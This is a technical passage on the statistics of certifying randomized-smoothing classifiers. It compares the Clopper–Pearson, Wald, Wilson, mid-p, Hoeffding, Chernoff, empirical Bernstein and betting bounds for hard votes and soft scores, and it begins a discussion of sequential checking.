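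The certifier can remove the infinite certificates by replacing every W below 0.1 with 0.1. This only lowers the bound, so the bound remains valid. For a unanimous count, the bound then cannot exceed 0.999954, and the average gain over Clopper–Pearson falls from 1 vote to 0.9. The change also limits how much a user can gain by redrawing, though redrawing still breaks the guarantee.

### The mid-p bound

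Always setting W to 1/2 gives the mid-p bound, which H. O. Lancaster's work on discrete tests made familiar. It is deterministic, so the objections to a random draw don't apply. For a unanimous count, the bound is (2α)^(1/n), or 0.999938, and for 99,000 votes it is 0.988995.

The mid-p bound is not valid. When the true p is just below 0.999938, all 100,000 votes agree with probability 0.002, and the bound is then too high, so its failure rate is twice the stated α. The rate can't be higher at any p, because the mid-p rule counts at least half the probability of every outcome on which the bound fails.

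The mid-p method looks safer than it is because the mid-p-value is an average. *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values* (2015) derives it by averaging the randomized p-value over its random draw, and *Minimally Discrete and Minimally Randomized p-Values* (2026) accordingly treats it as a smoothed version of the randomized p-value. When the tested hypothesis is true, the randomized p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, and the mid-p-value has the same mean but is less spread out. But a variable that is less spread out than a uniform one can still fall below 0.001 with probability 0.002, and a guarantee at α = 0.001 requires that probability to be at most 0.001. *Testing with p\*-values* (2020) therefore does not count the mid-p-value of a discrete statistic as a p-value in the strict sense.

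Agresti and Gottard recommend mid-p as a sensible compromise for general statistical work, where coverage close to the stated level may be good enough, but it is not good enough for a certificate. In the second running case, the violation is small, with a failure rate below about 0.00106 for p near 0.989, but mid-p improves the bound by only half a vote in 100,000. It improves the bound more when counts are near-unanimous, but the failure rate can then double.

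## Are the normal and Wilson approximations safe for certification?

The two best-known approximate bounds replace the binomial distribution with a normal curve, and neither is safe. The Wald bound, the usual textbook formula, is much too high when p_A is close to 1, where the certified radii are largest. At α = 0.001, the Wilson bound is too low in that range, which is harmless, but for some other values of p_A it exceeds p_A slightly more often than α allows.

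### Two bounds from the central limit theorem

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent draws approximately follows a normal distribution. The vote fraction p̂ = k/n is such an average. Its mean is the true p and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n), so for large n the ratio

(p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

behaves roughly like a standard normal variable. It exceeds z with probability of about α, where z = 3.09 for α = 0.001. The denominator contains the unknown p, and the two bounds deal with this differently.

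The Wald bound estimates the standard deviation from the data by putting p̂ in place of p:

L = p̂ − z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The Wilson bound, which dates from 1927, keeps the unknown p. It tests every candidate p with the standard deviation that the vote fraction would have if that candidate were true, and rejects the candidate if p̂ lies more than z of those standard deviations above it. At the boundary,

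(p̂ − p)² = z²·p(1 − p)/n,

which is a quadratic equation in p. Its smaller root is the bound:

L = [p̂ + z²/(2n) − z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

Clopper–Pearson inverts a test in the same way, but with the binomial tail instead of the normal one.

With 99,000 votes out of 100,000, the Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.988989. The Wald bound is slightly higher, at 0.989028, and the Wilson bound slightly lower, at 0.988980. These differences would hardly matter in practice, but they are much larger when the count is unanimous.

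### How the Wald bound fails near 1

If all the votes agree, p̂(1 − p̂) is 0, so the Wald formula subtracts nothing from p̂ and returns 1. This gives an infinite radius, just as the raw vote fraction does.

To see how often this happens, we again write p_A = 1 − λ/n, where λ is the average number of dissenting votes. For small λ, a sample with d dissenting votes gives a Wald bound of about 1 − (d + 3.09√d)/n. The bound is too high whenever d + 3.09√d is below λ. The table gives the resulting failure rates at n = 100,000 for a nominal rate of 0.1%.

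| λ | p_A | The Wald bound is too high when the sample has | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999999 | no dissenting votes | 90% |
| 1 | 0.99999 | no dissenting votes | 37% |
| 4 | 0.99996 | no dissenting votes | 1.8% |
| 5 | 0.99995 | at most one | 4.0% |
| 10 | 0.9999 | at most three | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.999 | at most 73 | 0.29% |
| 1,100 | 0.989 | at most 1,002 | 0.14% |

The failure rate tends to 100% as p_A approaches 1. It rises again between λ = 4 and λ = 5 because the bound from a sample with one dissenting vote covers λ only up to 4.09, so above that value these samples fail too. Even near the second running case, the bound fails about 40% more often than it should.

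Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, documented the same erratic behaviour in two-sided 95% intervals. At p = 0.005, the coverage of the Wald interval climbs to 0.945 as n grows to 591, then drops to 0.792 at n = 592. The cause is the same as in the table, except that p is near 0 instead of 1. For a 95% interval z is 1.96, so a sample with one success gives an upper limit of about 2.96/n. At n = 592 this limit falls just below 0.005, so the interval from such a sample no longer contains p. Coverage is also erratic at moderate probabilities. At p = 0.5 it is 0.951 with 17 observations but only 0.919 with 40.

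Textbooks usually restrict the formula to certain cases, such as when np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5, or at least 10. Brown and colleagues collected these conditions from 11 popular texts and found them defective. As n grows, the 95% interval's lowest coverage over the values of p that meet the condition is at most 0.875 with a threshold of 5 and 0.926 with a threshold of 10. In the table, λ = 10 meets the stricter condition, yet the failure rate is ten times the stated one. A certifier also can't check the condition, because p_A is unknown.

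Using the Clopper–Pearson bound for a unanimous count and the Wald bound for every other count would not make certification safe. The combined bound would allow for 6.91 dissenting votes when the sample has none but only 4.09 when it has one, so a first dissenting vote would increase the certified radius. The failure rate would also remain high. At λ = 5, 3.4% of runs have exactly one dissenting vote, and the bound would be too high in all of them.

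### Why the Wilson bound errs the other way

For a unanimous count, the Wilson formula reduces to

L = n/(n + z²).

At α = 0.001, z² is 9.55, so the Wilson bound for a unanimous sample is 0.999905, compared with 0.999931 for Clopper–Pearson. The Wilson bound allows for 9.55 dissenting votes, although ln(1/α) = 6.91 would be enough. The sample would have to be 38% larger for the Wilson bound to match the Clopper–Pearson bound.

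The reason is that the binomial distribution is skewed. When p is above 1/2, the number of votes for the class has a longer tail towards low counts than towards high ones. A lower bound fails only when the count is unusually high, which happens less often than the symmetric normal curve predicts. For the Wilson bound, the count must be more than 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, which can be impossible near p = 1. With λ dissenting votes on average, the standard deviation is about √λ, and even a unanimous count is only λ votes above the mean. The Wilson bound therefore never fails for λ below 9.55, and just above that value it fails in only about 0.007% of runs.

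The Wald lower bound can be too high because it estimates the spread from the same votes as p̂. When the count is too high by chance, p̂(1 − p̂) is too small, so the formula subtracts too little from an estimate that is already too high.

An expansion for large n shows the size of both errors. All these bounds start from p̂ − z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) and differ in what they subtract from it. Peter Hall worked out the correction for skewness in 1982. Liu and Kott, in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, give it, in effect, as

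(2p̂ − 1)(z²/3 + 1/6)/n.

For 99,000 votes, the skewness correction is 3.3 votes. Clopper–Pearson subtracts this plus another half vote because counts are whole numbers, 3.8 votes in total. Wald makes neither correction. Wilson subtracts (2p̂ − 1)·z²/(2n), which is equivalent to 4.7 votes. This exceeds the skewness correction by almost half, and Wilson makes no separate allowance for counts being whole numbers.

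### Where the Wilson bound fails too often

Near p̂ = 1/2 the binomial distribution is almost symmetric, so the skewness correction and Wilson's version of it both vanish. The Wilson lower bound is too high there because it omits the continuity correction of half a vote that Clopper–Pearson subtracts.

With n = 100 and 66 votes for the class, the Wilson bound is 0.5055, while Clopper–Pearson gives about 0.5017. If the true p is just below 0.5055, the probability of 66 or more votes is about 0.0013, which is 30% above the stated error rate of 0.001 and can produce a false certificate. With n = 99, a class needs 65 votes for its Wilson bound to exceed 1/2. A class with a true p of exactly 1/2 gets at least that many with probability about 0.0012.

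The excess shrinks as n grows because half a vote becomes small relative to the standard deviation of the count. At n = 100,000, the failure rate near p = 1/2 is at most about 0.00101. Certificate users wouldn't notice the difference, but the stated guarantee is still false.

This conclusion also follows without computing any failure rate. The Wilson bound is deterministic and rises with the count, and no valid bound of that kind can exceed Clopper–Pearson at any count. For large n and α = 0.001, the expansion puts Wilson above Clopper–Pearson for vote fractions from 1/2 to about 0.675, so Wilson can't be valid there. Above 0.675, Wilson is lower than Clopper–Pearson, so it certifies a smaller radius, and its guarantee is still weaker.

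For unanimous counts, the Wilson bound is conservative only when α is below about 0.03. At α = 0.05, z² is 2.71 and ln(1/α) is 3.00, so Wilson gives the higher bound, and for large n its failure rate reaches 6.7% instead of 5%. Liu and Kott examined one-sided 95% bounds with n = 30 and found that the Wilson lower bound generally has too much coverage when p is large. They also note that coverage for any of the methods can dip sharply just before p gets so close to 1 that the bound can't fail. For Wilson this dip lies just below p = 0.917, where all 30 votes agree with a probability of 7.5%.

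### Average coverage and worst-case coverage

Despite these faults, statisticians often recommend Wilson over Clopper–Pearson. Brown and colleagues call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" and recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for n up to 40. For larger n, they find the Wilson, Jeffreys and Agresti–Coull intervals comparable, and favour Agresti–Coull because it is the simplest to present.

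Their criterion is different from the one a certificate needs. They want a 95% interval to have coverage close to 95%, neither far above nor far below. They also average the coverage over all values of p, so too much coverage at some values compensates for too little at others. The Wilson and Jeffreys intervals therefore do very well by this measure, even for small n.

For a certificate, low failure rates at some values of p_A don't offset high rates at others, because each input has a single p_A. A uniform average over p also gives almost no weight to values near 1, where the certified radii are largest. Values above 0.9999 make up one ten-thousandth of the range, so at n = 100,000 the Wald bound's failures there add only about 0.00001 to its average failure rate, even though they occur at rates of up to 100%.

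Several statisticians objected to the criterion when the paper appeared. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that if the stated level can't be reached exactly, too much coverage is better than too little. Brown and colleagues replied that most statistical models are only approximations, so a guarantee of at least 95% is often an illusion. They granted, however, that the binomial model sometimes holds with very high precision, and smoothing is such a case. They had also made an exception in the paper for users who insist on coverage of at least 1 − α at every p, which is the condition Cohen and colleagues set for the bound in CERTIFY.

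Brown and colleagues' main results concern two-sided intervals, but a certificate uses only the lower end. A two-sided interval's coverage can look right because one end fails too often and the other too rarely. They explain that the main errors caused by skewness at the two ends cancel, even when each end is inaccurate on its own, and they name the Wald and Wilson intervals as examples.

Some well-known defects of the Wilson interval don't matter for smoothing. Its two-sided coverage at the 95% level drops to 0.838 at p = 0.1765/n and, by symmetry, at p = 1 − 0.1765/n. The lower end of the interval causes the drop near 0, but a lower bound near 0 can't produce a certificate. The drop near 1 comes from the upper end, which a certifier never uses.

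Cai, one of the three, studied one-sided intervals separately in a 2005 paper. He found that the Wald and Wilson bounds both have systematically biased coverage, and he proposed a bound that corrects for skewness more accurately. In Liu and Kott's comparison, the two biases run in opposite directions, and Cai's bound is one of the two best, with coverage close to 95% at most values of p. However, its coverage falls as low as 88% just before p gets so close to 1 that the bound can't fail. Coverage also falls short at α = 0.001. For a unanimous count, Cai's formula allows for only 5.98 dissenting votes, so its failure rate reaches 0.25%, two and a half times the stated rate.

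The worst-case coverage is easy to compute. Wang shows in *Exact confidence coefficients of confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that, under certain assumptions, an interval's coverage is lowest at one of its possible endpoints. For a lower bound that rises with the count, this follows from the sawtooth shape of the coverage. The failure rate peaks just below one of the n + 1 possible bounds, so a computer can find the worst case by checking each of them.

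A certifier could use this check to correct the Wilson bound, by lowering the α in the formula until the worst failure rate is at most 0.001. Casella suggested a different correction, moving the count by half a vote before computing the bound. He found in numerical studies, but did not prove, that this restores the coverage of the two-sided interval. Neither correction could give a certifier a larger radius than Clopper–Pearson does.

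### The Agresti–Coull and Jeffreys bounds

The Agresti–Coull bound adds z²/2 imaginary votes for the class and z²/2 against it, then applies the Wald formula to the new totals. This means adding about two of each for a two-sided 95% interval, and 4.77 of each at α = 0.001, even to a unanimous count. The interval always contains the Wilson interval, so its lower bound is never higher than Wilson's. That lower bound can still be invalid near p = 1/2, where its failure rate is about 0.12% at n = 100. The Jeffreys bound is Bayesian. It starts from a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior for p and takes the α-quantile of the posterior, Beta(k + 1/2, n − k + 1/2). This is the Clopper–Pearson formula with half a vote added to the count, and it closely approximates the mid-p bound over most of the range. Like the mid-p bound, it can therefore fail more often than α. For a unanimous count it allows for only 5.41 dissenting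 votes, and its failure rate reaches 0.45%. Brown and colleagues replaced the bound for a unanimous count with the Clopper–Pearson value, but that isn't enough at α = 0.001, because samples with one dissenting vote still push the failure rate to 0.27%.

The table below compares the bounds in the two running cases. Each failure rate is for a true p just below the bound, where an overestimate is most likely for that count.

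| Bound | All votes agree | Failure rate | 99,000 votes agree | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 1 | near 100% | 0.989028 | 0.15% |
| Jeffreys | 0.999946 | 0.45% | 0.988995 | 0.11% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.999931 | 0.10% | 0.988989 | 0.10% |
| Wilson | 0.999905 | 0.007% | 0.988980 | 0.09% |
| Agresti–Coull | 0.999885 | 0.001% | 0.988979 | 0.09% |

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, found that the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals are on average shorter than the Wald interval except when p is near 0 or 1. The Wald interval is shorter near those ends because it understates the uncertainty, not because it is more precise.

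### Use in smoothing

Smoothing researchers use the normal approximation to study certificates, not to issue them. In *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, Seferis and colleagues (2024) wanted a formula for how the certified radius shrinks with fewer samples. Clopper–Pearson has no closed form for most counts, so they used the central limit theorem to derive a simpler approximate bound. They compared the two bounds by averaging each over 100 repetitions for several values of p_A and n. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the same approximation to models that process both images and text.

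An approximation that is right on average suits this purpose, since a planner wants to know the typical radius at a given n. But the comparison doesn't test whether the approximation could replace Clopper–Pearson in a certificate. Two bounds can have nearly equal averages and very different failure rates, and 100 repetitions can't measure a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Seferis and colleagues cite the common rule that the normal approximation applies from n = 30, but no fixed n is large enough for every p_A.

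The Wilson bound doesn't seem to be widely used in smoothing. People are more likely to use the Wald bound by accident, because it is the default in the statsmodels function. Most certificates would then change only slightly, but the lower bound would be 1 whenever all the noisy samples were assigned the same class.

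## When are Hoeffding, Chernoff and empirical Bernstein bounds the right choice?

The Hoeffding, Chernoff and empirical Bernstein bounds are useful mainly when a classifier reports soft scores, such as softmax outputs between 0 and 1, instead of hard votes of 0 or 1. All three are concentration inequalities, which limit the probability that an average of independent quantities is far from its expected value. They require few assumptions about those quantities beyond their range. Unlike the Wald and Wilson approximations, they hold for every p_A and every n, but on hard votes none of them exceeds the Clopper–Pearson bound.

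### Hoeffding's bound

Hoeffding's inequality gives the lower bound

L = k/n − √(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

The Hoeffding margin depends only on n and α. At n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 it is 0.00588, so the lower bound is 0.994123 when all votes agree and 0.984123 when 99,000 agree.

Hoeffding's formula ignores the variance of the votes. A single vote has variance p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2, and the margin has to be wide enough for that case. There it equals 3.72 standard deviations of the vote fraction, only 20% more than the 3.09 given by the normal curve. At p = 0.99 the vote fraction varies much less, so the same margin equals 18.7 standard deviations.

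After 100,000 unanimous votes, Hoeffding's lower bound is 0.994123 and Clopper–Pearson's is 0.999931. These bounds allow for 588 and 6.91 dissenting votes per 100,000, respectively. Clopper–Pearson reaches 0.994123 with only 1,172 unanimous votes, while Hoeffding's bound requires about 724 million to reach 0.999931.

Hoeffding's formula is useful for planning because it can be solved for the sample size n. A margin of 0.01 at α = 0.001 requires 34,539 samples, whatever the value of p_A.

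### The Chernoff bound

Chernoff's method starts from Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity reaches a given value with probability at most its mean divided by that value. Applied to e^(tK), where K is the count and t is any positive number, it gives

P(K ≥ k) ≤ e^(−tk) · (1 − p + p·e^t)ⁿ.

For k/n above p, the best choice of t turns the right-hand side into exp(−n·KL(k/n ‖ p)), where

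KL(q ‖ p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

is the relative entropy, a measure of how far a coin with probability q differs from one with probability p. The lower bound is the smallest p, up to k/n, that this limit does not rule out:

L = inf{p ≤ k/n : n·KL(k/n ‖ p) < ln(1/α)}.

When every vote agrees, k/n is 1 and KL(1 ‖ p) is −ln p. The Chernoff limit on the tail probability is then pⁿ, the exact probability of a unanimous count, so the lower bound on p is α^(1/n), the same as Clopper–Pearson. Markov's inequality is exact here because the best t is infinitely large, so counts below n contribute nothing.

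For other counts, the Chernoff bound is looser than Clopper–Pearson. With 99,000 votes it is 0.988785, which allows for about 20 more dissenting votes. If the true p lies just below this bound, the count reaches 99,000 in only about 0.011% of runs, roughly a ninth of α.

Hoeffding's bound follows from Chernoff's because KL(q ‖ p) is always at least 2(q − p)², so it can never be the higher of the two. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2022) points out that Hoeffding's paper containing the inequality also includes a tighter one of the relative-entropy type.

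### The empirical Bernstein bound

Bernstein's inequality takes the variance into account. If each sample has variance V, the average falls short of or exceeds its expected value by more than

√(2V·ln(1/α)/n) + ln(1/α)/(3n)

with probability at most α in each direction. The certifier doesn't know V, so it has to estimate it from the sample, and that estimate may be too low. Maurer and Pontil (2009) allowed for this. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, quote their result, which as a lower bound reads

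L = m − √(2S·ln(2/α)/n) − 7·ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)),

where m is the sample average and S the sample variance.

The constants come from two steps that can each fail. Half of α covers Bernstein's inequality and the other half covers an upper limit on the true standard deviation,

√V ≤ √S + √(2·ln(2/α)/(n − 1)),

which is why the logarithm contains 2/α. Putting this limit into Bernstein's inequality adds 2·ln(2/α)/(n − 1) to the existing third of ln(2/α)/n, and the two together are at most 7/3 of ln(2/α)/(n − 1). Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, prints the inequality with ln(1/α) and the same constant 7/3. That version leaves out the division of α, and this proof doesn't support it.

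When all 100,000 votes agree, the sample variance is 0, so only the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound is subtracted. That term is 0.000177, equivalent to 17.7 dissenting votes, and the bound is 0.999823. When 99,000 of the 100,000 votes agree, the variance term subtracts 0.001227 and the last term subtracts 0.000177, which leaves a bound of 0.988596.

### Why Clopper–Pearson wins on hard votes

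| Bound | All votes agree | Dissenting votes allowed for | 99,000 votes agree | Dissenting votes allowed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.999931 | 6.9 | 0.988989 | 1,101.1 |
| Chernoff | 0.999931 | 6.9 | 0.988785 | 1,121.5 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.999823 | 17.7 | 0.988596 | 1,140.4 |
| Hoeffding | 0.994123 | 587.7 | 0.984123 | 1,587.7 |

One might expect empirical Bernstein to have an advantage, since it uses the sample variance and Clopper–Pearson doesn't. But if every vote is 0 or 1, the count determines the sample variance:

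S = (k/n)(1 − k/n) · n/(n − 1).

S adds no information once k is known, so all three inequalities give a deterministic bound from the count alone. Each bound is valid and, once uninformative negative values are replaced with 0, never decreases as the count increases. No valid bound with these properties can exceed Clopper–Pearson, so Clopper–Pearson is at least as high as the other three for every n, k and α. The order of the other three varies; for example, Hoeffding's bound is higher than empirical Bernstein when the votes split evenly.

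### Independent votes with unequal probabilities

A count is binomial only if every vote has the same probability, as in CERTIFY. The votes used to certify an average over several fixed starting points do not meet this condition.

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* contains such a case, in an experiment on simulated robot navigation. It certifies the probability that a controller incurs no safety cost before it reaches its first goal or has taken 500 steps. The experiment fixes 256 starting states and runs each controller once from each of them with fresh noise. The chance of success differs between states, and the target is its average over the 256. With S successes, the lower bound is

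S/256 − √(ln(6/0.001)/(2 · 256)),

where the 6 divides the failure probability among three controllers with two settings each. The margin is 0.130. The six counts run from 187 to 211, and the bounds from 0.600 to 0.694.

Hoeffding's inequality applies to this design because it requires independence but not equal probabilities. According to the paper, a Clopper–Pearson bound could be used if each run drew its starting state at random, since the outcomes would then be identically distributed.

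Clopper–Pearson is also valid for the fixed states. A count of successes with unequal probabilities varies less than a binomial count with the same average probability. Its variance is smaller by the sum of the squared deviations from that average. Hoeffding proved in 1956 that a count of k or more is also at most as likely as under that binomial distribution, provided that k is at least one above the expected count. At failure probabilities this small, all the counts that make Clopper–Pearson fail are that high. For 211 successes, Clopper–Pearson would give a lower bound of about 0.726 instead of 0.694.

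### Soft scores

A base classifier usually computes a score for every class before it picks one, and a hard vote keeps only which score was highest. The soft smoothed classifier instead averages each class's score over the noise and returns the class with the highest expected score. The certifier needs a lower bound on that expected score.

The radius formula still applies when the function can take any value between 0 and 1, because the worst case for a given average takes only the values 0 and 1, with a flat boundary between them. Delattre and colleagues use this result from earlier work by Salman and colleagues. So if L is a valid lower bound on the expected score, σ·Φ⁻¹(L) is a valid radius.

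A sum of scores is not a binomial count, so Clopper–Pearson doesn't apply to it. The Hoeffding, Chernoff and empirical Bernstein bounds do apply, with the average score in place of k/n. The Chernoff bound holds for scores because, for z between 0 and 1, the curve e^(tz) lies on or below the straight line joining its values at z = 0 and z = 1, so a score with mean μ satisfies the same inequality as a vote with probability μ.

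Suppose there are two classes, and on each noisy copy the top class scores 0.95 with probability 0.6 and 0.45 with probability 0.4. The expected score is 0.75 and the variance is 0.06. Suppose also that n = 1,000, α = 0.001, and the top class scores 0.95 on exactly 600 of the sampled copies.

- Hard votes: 600 of the 1,000 copies vote for the class, and Clopper–Pearson gives 0.551.
- Soft scores: the average is 0.75. Hoeffding gives 0.691, Chernoff 0.697 and empirical Bernstein 0.702.

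The soft certificate is much larger almost entirely because the average score is 0.75 and the vote fraction is 0.6. The two bounds are about equally tight, since empirical Bernstein subtracts 0.048 from the average score and Clopper–Pearson subtracts 0.049 from the vote fraction.

The vote probability and the expected score belong to two different smoothed classifiers, which may return different classes. Suppose there are two classes, and class A scores 0.55 with probability 0.6 and 0.05 otherwise. A wins the vote, but its expected score is only 0.35, so the other class wins on average. A soft certificate therefore applies only to a deployed system that averages scores.

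Hard votes can also give the larger bound. Suppose the top class scores 0.7 with probability 0.95 and 0.3 otherwise, again with n = 1,000. Hard voting gives 950 votes out of 1,000 and a bound of about 0.925. The soft scores average 0.68, and empirical Bernstein gives a bound of 0.651. No tighter inequality could close this gap, because the expected soft score is itself only 0.68. Hard voting gives the larger bound because it counts each score of 0.7 as a full vote, ignoring the network's low confidence.

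Empirical Bernstein is not always the best of the three for soft scores. At α = 0.001, its last term lowers the bound by 17.7/n even if the scores never vary, so with fewer than about 90 samples Hoeffding's bound is higher whatever the variance. With 1,000 samples, empirical Bernstein beats Hoeffding if the sample variance is below 0.11. With 100,000 samples, a variance of 0.21 is low enough, and the largest possible variance is about 0.25.

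Clopper–Pearson can also handle soft scores if the certifier replaces each score s with a random vote that is 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise. These votes have the same expected value as the scores, and the number of 1s is exactly binomial. In the first example, a typical count is 750, for which Clopper–Pearson gives a lower bound of 0.706, slightly higher than empirical Bernstein gives. However, the random votes add noise, which raises the variance per sample from 0.06 to 0.19, so empirical Bernstein gives the higher bound beyond about 1,700 samples. Another drawback, shared with the randomized binomial bound, is that a user can redraw the votes and keep the best result.

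### Soft scores in practice

According to Delattre et al., two early smoothing papers, Lecuyer et al. (2019) and Levine et al. (2020), averaged outputs between 0 and 1 and used Hoeffding's inequality. Lecuyer et al. also mentioned empirical Bernstein as a possibility.

Delattre and colleagues built a procedure around the empirical Bernstein bound. If a score changes by at most L_f per unit of distance in the input (its Lipschitz constant), its variance under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is at most σ²·L_f². With σ = 0.5 and L_f = 0.5, for example, the variance is at most 0.0625, a quarter of the maximum for a score between 0 and 1. But computing the Lipschitz constant of an ordinary network is intractable, and this limit may be far above the actual variance, so they estimate the variance from samples instead.

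Hard voting can greatly increase the variance of low-variance scores. For example, if a score is symmetric around 1/2 and varies little, a hard vote based on which side of 1/2 it falls still has variance 1/4. But hard voting also maximizes the margin between the classes, so the best way to convert network outputs to scores depends on the input.

Their procedure, LVM-RS (for Lipschitz-variance-margin randomized smoothing), chooses this conversion for each input from three functions:

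- hardmax gives the top class a score of 1 and the rest 0, which is a hard vote;
- softmax gives every class a positive score, in proportion to the exponential of the network's output for it;
- sparsemax finds the nearest vector of probabilities to the outputs, and usually sets many scores to exactly 0.

The procedure first divides the outputs by a temperature. Low temperatures bring softmax and sparsemax closer to hardmax, and high temperatures even out the scores. On a preliminary sample of n₀ noisy copies, the procedure tries each function at 50 temperatures between 0.01 and 50, corrects the average scores with the empirical Bernstein bound, and picks the function and temperature that give the largest radius. As in CERTIFY, it then computes the certificate from n separate noisy copies.

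The baseline was a pretrained system by Carlini and colleagues (2023), in which a denoising model cleans each noisy image before a vision transformer classifies it. It used hard votes and Clopper–Pearson. Both methods used α = 0.001. For each radius, Delattre and colleagues reported the best certified accuracy over noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a method classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius.

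On CIFAR-10, with 100,000 samples, LVM-RS raised certified accuracy from 58.25% to 60.22% at radius 0.5 and from 29.91% to 32.35% at radius 1. The time per image barely changed, at about 7.1 seconds. On ImageNet, with 10,000 samples, the gain was 2.3 percentage points at radius 1, zero at radius 1.5, and 1.9 points at radius 2. The gains were larger at a fixed high noise level. With σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.3 rose from 39.15% to 51.23%.

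The two methods differ, or may differ, in the inequality, the conversion to scores and the radius formula. The inequality cannot account for the gain, because empirical Bernstein never gives a higher bound than Clopper–Pearson on the same hard votes. It does make soft scores usable, and it loosens the bound less than Hoeffding's inequality does. Delattre and colleagues plot the radii from empirical Bernstein and Hoeffding for 1,000 ImageNet images, but they leave out Clopper–Pearson because it applies only to binomial data.

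On the one ImageNet image shown, at σ = 1, converting to scores with softmax or sparsemax at a well-chosen temperature gives a larger radius than hardmax. However, all the curves use empirical Bernstein, so hardmax doesn't get the tighter bound that hard votes would allow. One image also can't show how much of the average gain comes from the choice of conversion.

The radius formula matters when the noise is high. LVM-RS uses

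R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_B is the expected score of the runner-up class. With strong noise, whatever the top class doesn't get spreads over many classes, so the simpler formula σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A), which uses 1 − p_A for p_B, gives a smaller radius or none. In a comparison on some ImageNet images, the two formulas agreed at σ = 0.25, but at σ = 0.5 they gave 1.28 and 0.59. Only the direction of this comparison is reliable, because several of the published radii are too large for the stated settings. With 10,000 samples, α = 0.001 and σ = 0.25, empirical Bernstein allows a radius of at most 0.73, and the table lists 5.89.

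Delattre and colleagues say they computed the certified accuracies with the two-class formula, but they don't say how they bounded the runner-up class for the baseline. If the baseline in effect used the simpler formula, part of the gain at high noise comes from the two-class formula rather than from soft scores. A fair test would use hard votes with Clopper–Pearson bounds on both classes and apply the same two-class formula.

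Two features of the procedure also weaken its guarantee. The published algorithm gives each class's bound the full α, although the radius relies on bounds for two classes. The conversion also depends on the input, so the certificate covers only the smoothed classifier chosen at x. If an attacker changes the input, running LVM-RS again may select a different conversion and produce a classifier that the first certificate doesn't cover.

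### Betting bounds

Empirical Bernstein pays separately for estimating the variance. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas avoid this with bounds that come from a betting game. To test whether the expected score could be as low as some candidate m, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the scores will be higher. After each score X the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ·(X − m),

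where λ is the size of the bet. The gambler must fix λ before seeing X and keep it small enough that the wealth can't become negative.

If the expected score is m or lower, each factor has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected final wealth is also at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the final wealth then reaches 1/α with probability at most α. The certifier therefore rejects m if the wealth after n scores is at least 1/α, which is 1,000 here. The lower bound is the smallest m that it does not reject.

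In the example with scores of 0.95 and 0.45, a constant bet of λ = 0.47 gives a lower bound of 0.721, which is 0.029 below the average of 0.75. The empirical Bernstein bound is 0.048 below the average. A normal approximation with the true variance would be 0.024 below it, so the betting bound has little room for improvement.

That bet is close to the best one for this distribution, which a certifier wouldn't know. But it can estimate a good λ from the preliminary sample that picks the class, since those scores are independent of the ones in the certificate. A rough estimate is enough, because any λ between 0.3 and 0.7 gives at least 0.717 here. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas instead adjust the bets during the game, using the scores already seen, and may bet differently for each m.

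"Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting" reports much narrower intervals than those from Hoeffding or empirical Bernstein inequalities. In one test, which uses 95% intervals for a beta distribution with mean 0.25 and small variance, the betting intervals adapt to both the variance and the asymmetry. The algorithms are available in a Python package. On hard votes, which are 0 or 1, a constant bet makes the final wealth depend only on the count, so the resulting lower bound can't exceed Clopper–Pearson at a fixed n. The advantage of betting on hard votes is that they can be checked as they arrive.

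Work on randomized smoothing has barely tested betting bounds on soft scores. Liang ran CIFAR-10 experiments with 100 to 500 samples using a confidence sequence from the same paper as these bounds, but it was a variant of empirical Bernstein. The published tables use that sequence throughout and compare two ways of estimating the margin between classes, so they don't show how much a better bound would help.

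## What does it cost to check the counts while sampling continues?

A certifier that checks the votes as they arrive, and stops once it can decide, needs a lower bound that holds at every check. Such bounds are usually lower than Clopper–Pearson for the same number of votes. After 100,000 unanimous votes, the two constructions that Voráček introduced to smoothing allow for true dissent rates of about 13 and 19 per 100,000, compared with 6.9 for Clopper–Pearson. But a certifier that only has to decide whether an input is robust at a preset radius often needs a few hundred or a few thousand votes instead of 100,000.

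Voráček describes two situations in which a fixed n is awkward. The first ten of 100,000 votes may already show that an input can't be certified, so the other 99,990 are wasted. Or all 100,000 votes may fall just short of certifying the input, and the certifier can't draw more and test again because the first test has already used up α.

### Why repeated checks break a fixed-n bound

Suppose two classes split the noise evenly, so each has a true probability of 1/2. The certifier computes the Clopper–Pearson bound at α = 0.001 after 10, 20 and 30 votes, and issues a certificate as soon as the bound exceeds 1/2.

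| Votes so far | Votes needed for a bound above 1/2 | Chance at this check alone | Chance at this check or an earlier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.098% | 0.098% |
| 20 | 18 | 0.020% | 0.112% |
| 30 | 24 | 0.072% | 0.173% |

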